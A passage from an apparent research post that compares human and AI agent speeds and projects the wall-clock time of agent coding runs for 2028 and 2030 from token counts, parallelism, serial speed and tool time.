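| Typing | 60 words per minute | Claude Opus 5.5: 4,230 words per minute | 70 times |
| Thought in fragments | 380 words per minute | Claude Opus 5.5: 4,230 words per minute | 11 times |
| Thought in full sentences | 4,200 words per minute | Claude Opus 5.5: 4,230 words per minute | 1 time |
| Computation | 10¹⁵ operations per second | DeepSeek V4 Pro: 7.6 × 10¹² | 0.008 times |
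| Finished software tasks | Varies | Typical agents, according to METR | Several times |
| Finished web errands | 266 seconds | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 698 seconds | 0.4 times |

The highest ratio is about 9,000 times the lowest. The figure for DeepSeek counts two operations for each of the 49 billion parameters it uses per token, at 78 tokens per second. Even with 100 times as many parameters at the same speed, the figure would be below the brain's estimated rate.

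Finished tasks are the right measure for someone waiting for a result. Counting them also addresses Erdil's objection about quality, because the comparison includes only work that reaches the same standard. However, the answer depends on the kind of task.

One participant in the 2024 discussion expected AI systems that could do everything a start-up founder does, except wait for other people, 10 to 100 times as fast, though perhaps not for decades. Another expected the same speedup for AI researchers if language models ever became able to do research on their own. Agents haven't reached this range in the broad comparisons so far. The largest average speed advantage in the studies above was about 8.5 times, on tasks that both people and agents completed.

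### Putting the forecasts into a whole run

At Dean's 430 tokens per second, the 40 minutes of writing in the invented 60-minute run would shrink to 4.7 minutes, and the whole run would take 24.7 minutes. Gwern's estimate equates to 225,000 tokens per second, about 500 times Dean's figure. The writing would then take half a second, but the run would still take 20 minutes because the time spent on tools would not change. A forecast of task time therefore needs assumptions about tool speed as well as writing speed.

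The following projection makes such assumptions for the end of 2028 and the end of 2030. It is a calculation, not a finding, and the ranges are judgements based on the evidence named below. The task and the quality of the result stay fixed, and nobody interrupts the agent. The formula is the one for wall-clock time, without the small term for reading inputs:

**time = tokens written ÷ gain from parallel work ÷ serial speed + tool time**

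| Input | Today | 2028: low, middle, high | 2030: low, middle, high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens written | 120,000 | 100,000, 60,000, 30,000 | 80,000, 30,000, 12,000 |
| Gain from parallel work | 1 | 1, 1.25, 2 | 1, 1.5, 3 |
| Tokens per second | 50 | 50, 150, 750 | 75, 400, 2,000 |
| Tool time | 20 min | 20, 15, 7 min | 20, 10, 4 min |

"Low" means little progress and "high" means a lot.

**Tokens written.** The low case is based on Epoch AI's older price trends, in which the number of tokens needed for a fixed score hardly fell. More recent models seem to do better. Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a popular web framework, tested 17 models on programming tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 cost about half as much to run as Fable 5 and scored 92% instead of 90%. If both have the same token prices, this suggests that Fable 5.1 used roughly half as many tokens, although each task was run only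 three times. The middle case assumes that token use halves every two years. In the high case, it falls tenfold by 2030. Cutting out reasoning wouldn't be enough to achieve this, since reasoning made up at most 68% of the tokens in the runs of Yuan and colleagues. Agents would also have to take fewer steps.

The low case assumes no speedup from parallel work, because most coding tasks are hard to divide. The high case assumes a threefold speedup by 2030, the same as with the nine subagents in the earlier example.

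**Serial speed.** In the low case, speed stays flat until 2028, as it has since 2024, and then improves slightly. In the middle case, ordinary service reaches roughly the speed Dean forecast for the end of 2027, three years late. The high case assumes that Ultrafast's speed becomes normal by 2028 and that speed reaches 2,000 tokens per second by 2030, about the limit that Davies and colleagues calculated for large models on better hardware.

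**Tool time** has the weakest evidence, because few people have tracked it over time. Tools may not get faster at all if more agents compete for the same machines. But Choi and colleagues cut average task time by up to 32% just by scheduling tools better, and agents repeat many tests and searches unnecessarily. The high case would require workspaces prepared in advance, tests limited to what has changed, and far fewer tool calls.

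These inputs give the following times:

| Case | Writing | Tools | Whole run | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 40 min | 20 min | 60 min | 1 |
| 2028, low | 33 min | 20 min | 53 min | 1.1 |
| 2028, middle | 5.3 min | 15 min | 20 min | 3.0 |
| 2028, high | 0.3 min | 7 min | 7 min | 8.2 |
| 2030, low | 18 min | 20 min | 38 min | 1.6 |
| 2030, middle | 0.8 min | 10 min | 11 min | 5.5 |
| 2030, high | 2 seconds | 4 min | 4 min | 15 |

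In the middle case, the agent's writing becomes 48 times as fast by 2030, but the whole run becomes only 5.5 times as fast. The low and high cases are unlikely, because all four inputs would have to turn out badly for the low case or well for the high case. They aren't impossible, since some inputs depend on each other. For example, an agent that needs fewer steps also writes fewer tokens and makes fewer tool calls.

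A customer with access to Ultrafast could already get close to the middle case for 2028. At 750 tokens per second, writing all 120,000 tokens takes 2.7 minutes, and the whole run takes about 23 minutes. Most of any further speedup for that customer would have to come from tools.

### Which input matters most

To compare the inputs, start with the middle case and move one input at a time from its low to its high value:

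| Input changed | Run in 2028 | Run in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 min | 11 min |
| Tokens written | 18–24 min | 10–12 min |
| Gain from parallel work | 18–22 min | 10–11 min |
| Serial speed | 16–31 min | 10–14 min |
| Tool time | 12–25 min | 5–21 min |

For 2028, serial speed makes the most difference, slightly ahead of tool time. If models keep writing 50 tokens per second, the run takes 31 minutes instead of 20. For 2030, tool time matters far more than anything else. The writing takes less than a minute, so writing 2,000 tokens per second instead of 400 saves only 40 seconds.

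This depends on how the run divides between writing and tools today. Two thirds writing lies between the extremes that researchers have measured for coding. In the developers' sessions that Zhu and colleagues studied, writing took 40% of the response time. *your agents are not time aware* (2026), an earlier post from the AgentTime research, reports that writing took more than 80% of the time on ProgramBench. For machine-learning research, Chang and colleagues measured about 10%. Applying the middle case to other 60-minute runs gives:

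| Share of the run spent writing today | Run in 2028 | Run in 2030 | Speedup by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15 min | 7 min | 8.6 |
| 67% | 20 min | 11 min | 5.5 |
| 40% | 30 min | 19 min | 3.2 |
| 10% | 41 min | 27 min | 2.2 |

The last row is the least certain because it assumes that experiments speed up as much as other tools. Some experiments could speed up more, and others not at all.

Most runs are much shorter than an hour. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko measured medians of 13 minutes for Fable 5.1 and 10 minutes for Astra. If two thirds of the time is writing, the middle case would cut both medians to about 2 minutes by 2030.

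The projection also leaves out the time an agent waits for people to answer its questions. If the agent asked three questions during the middle run in 2030, and each was answered after the median delay of 1.4 minutes, the run would take 15 minutes instead of 11. The agent would then spend five times as long waiting for answers as writing.
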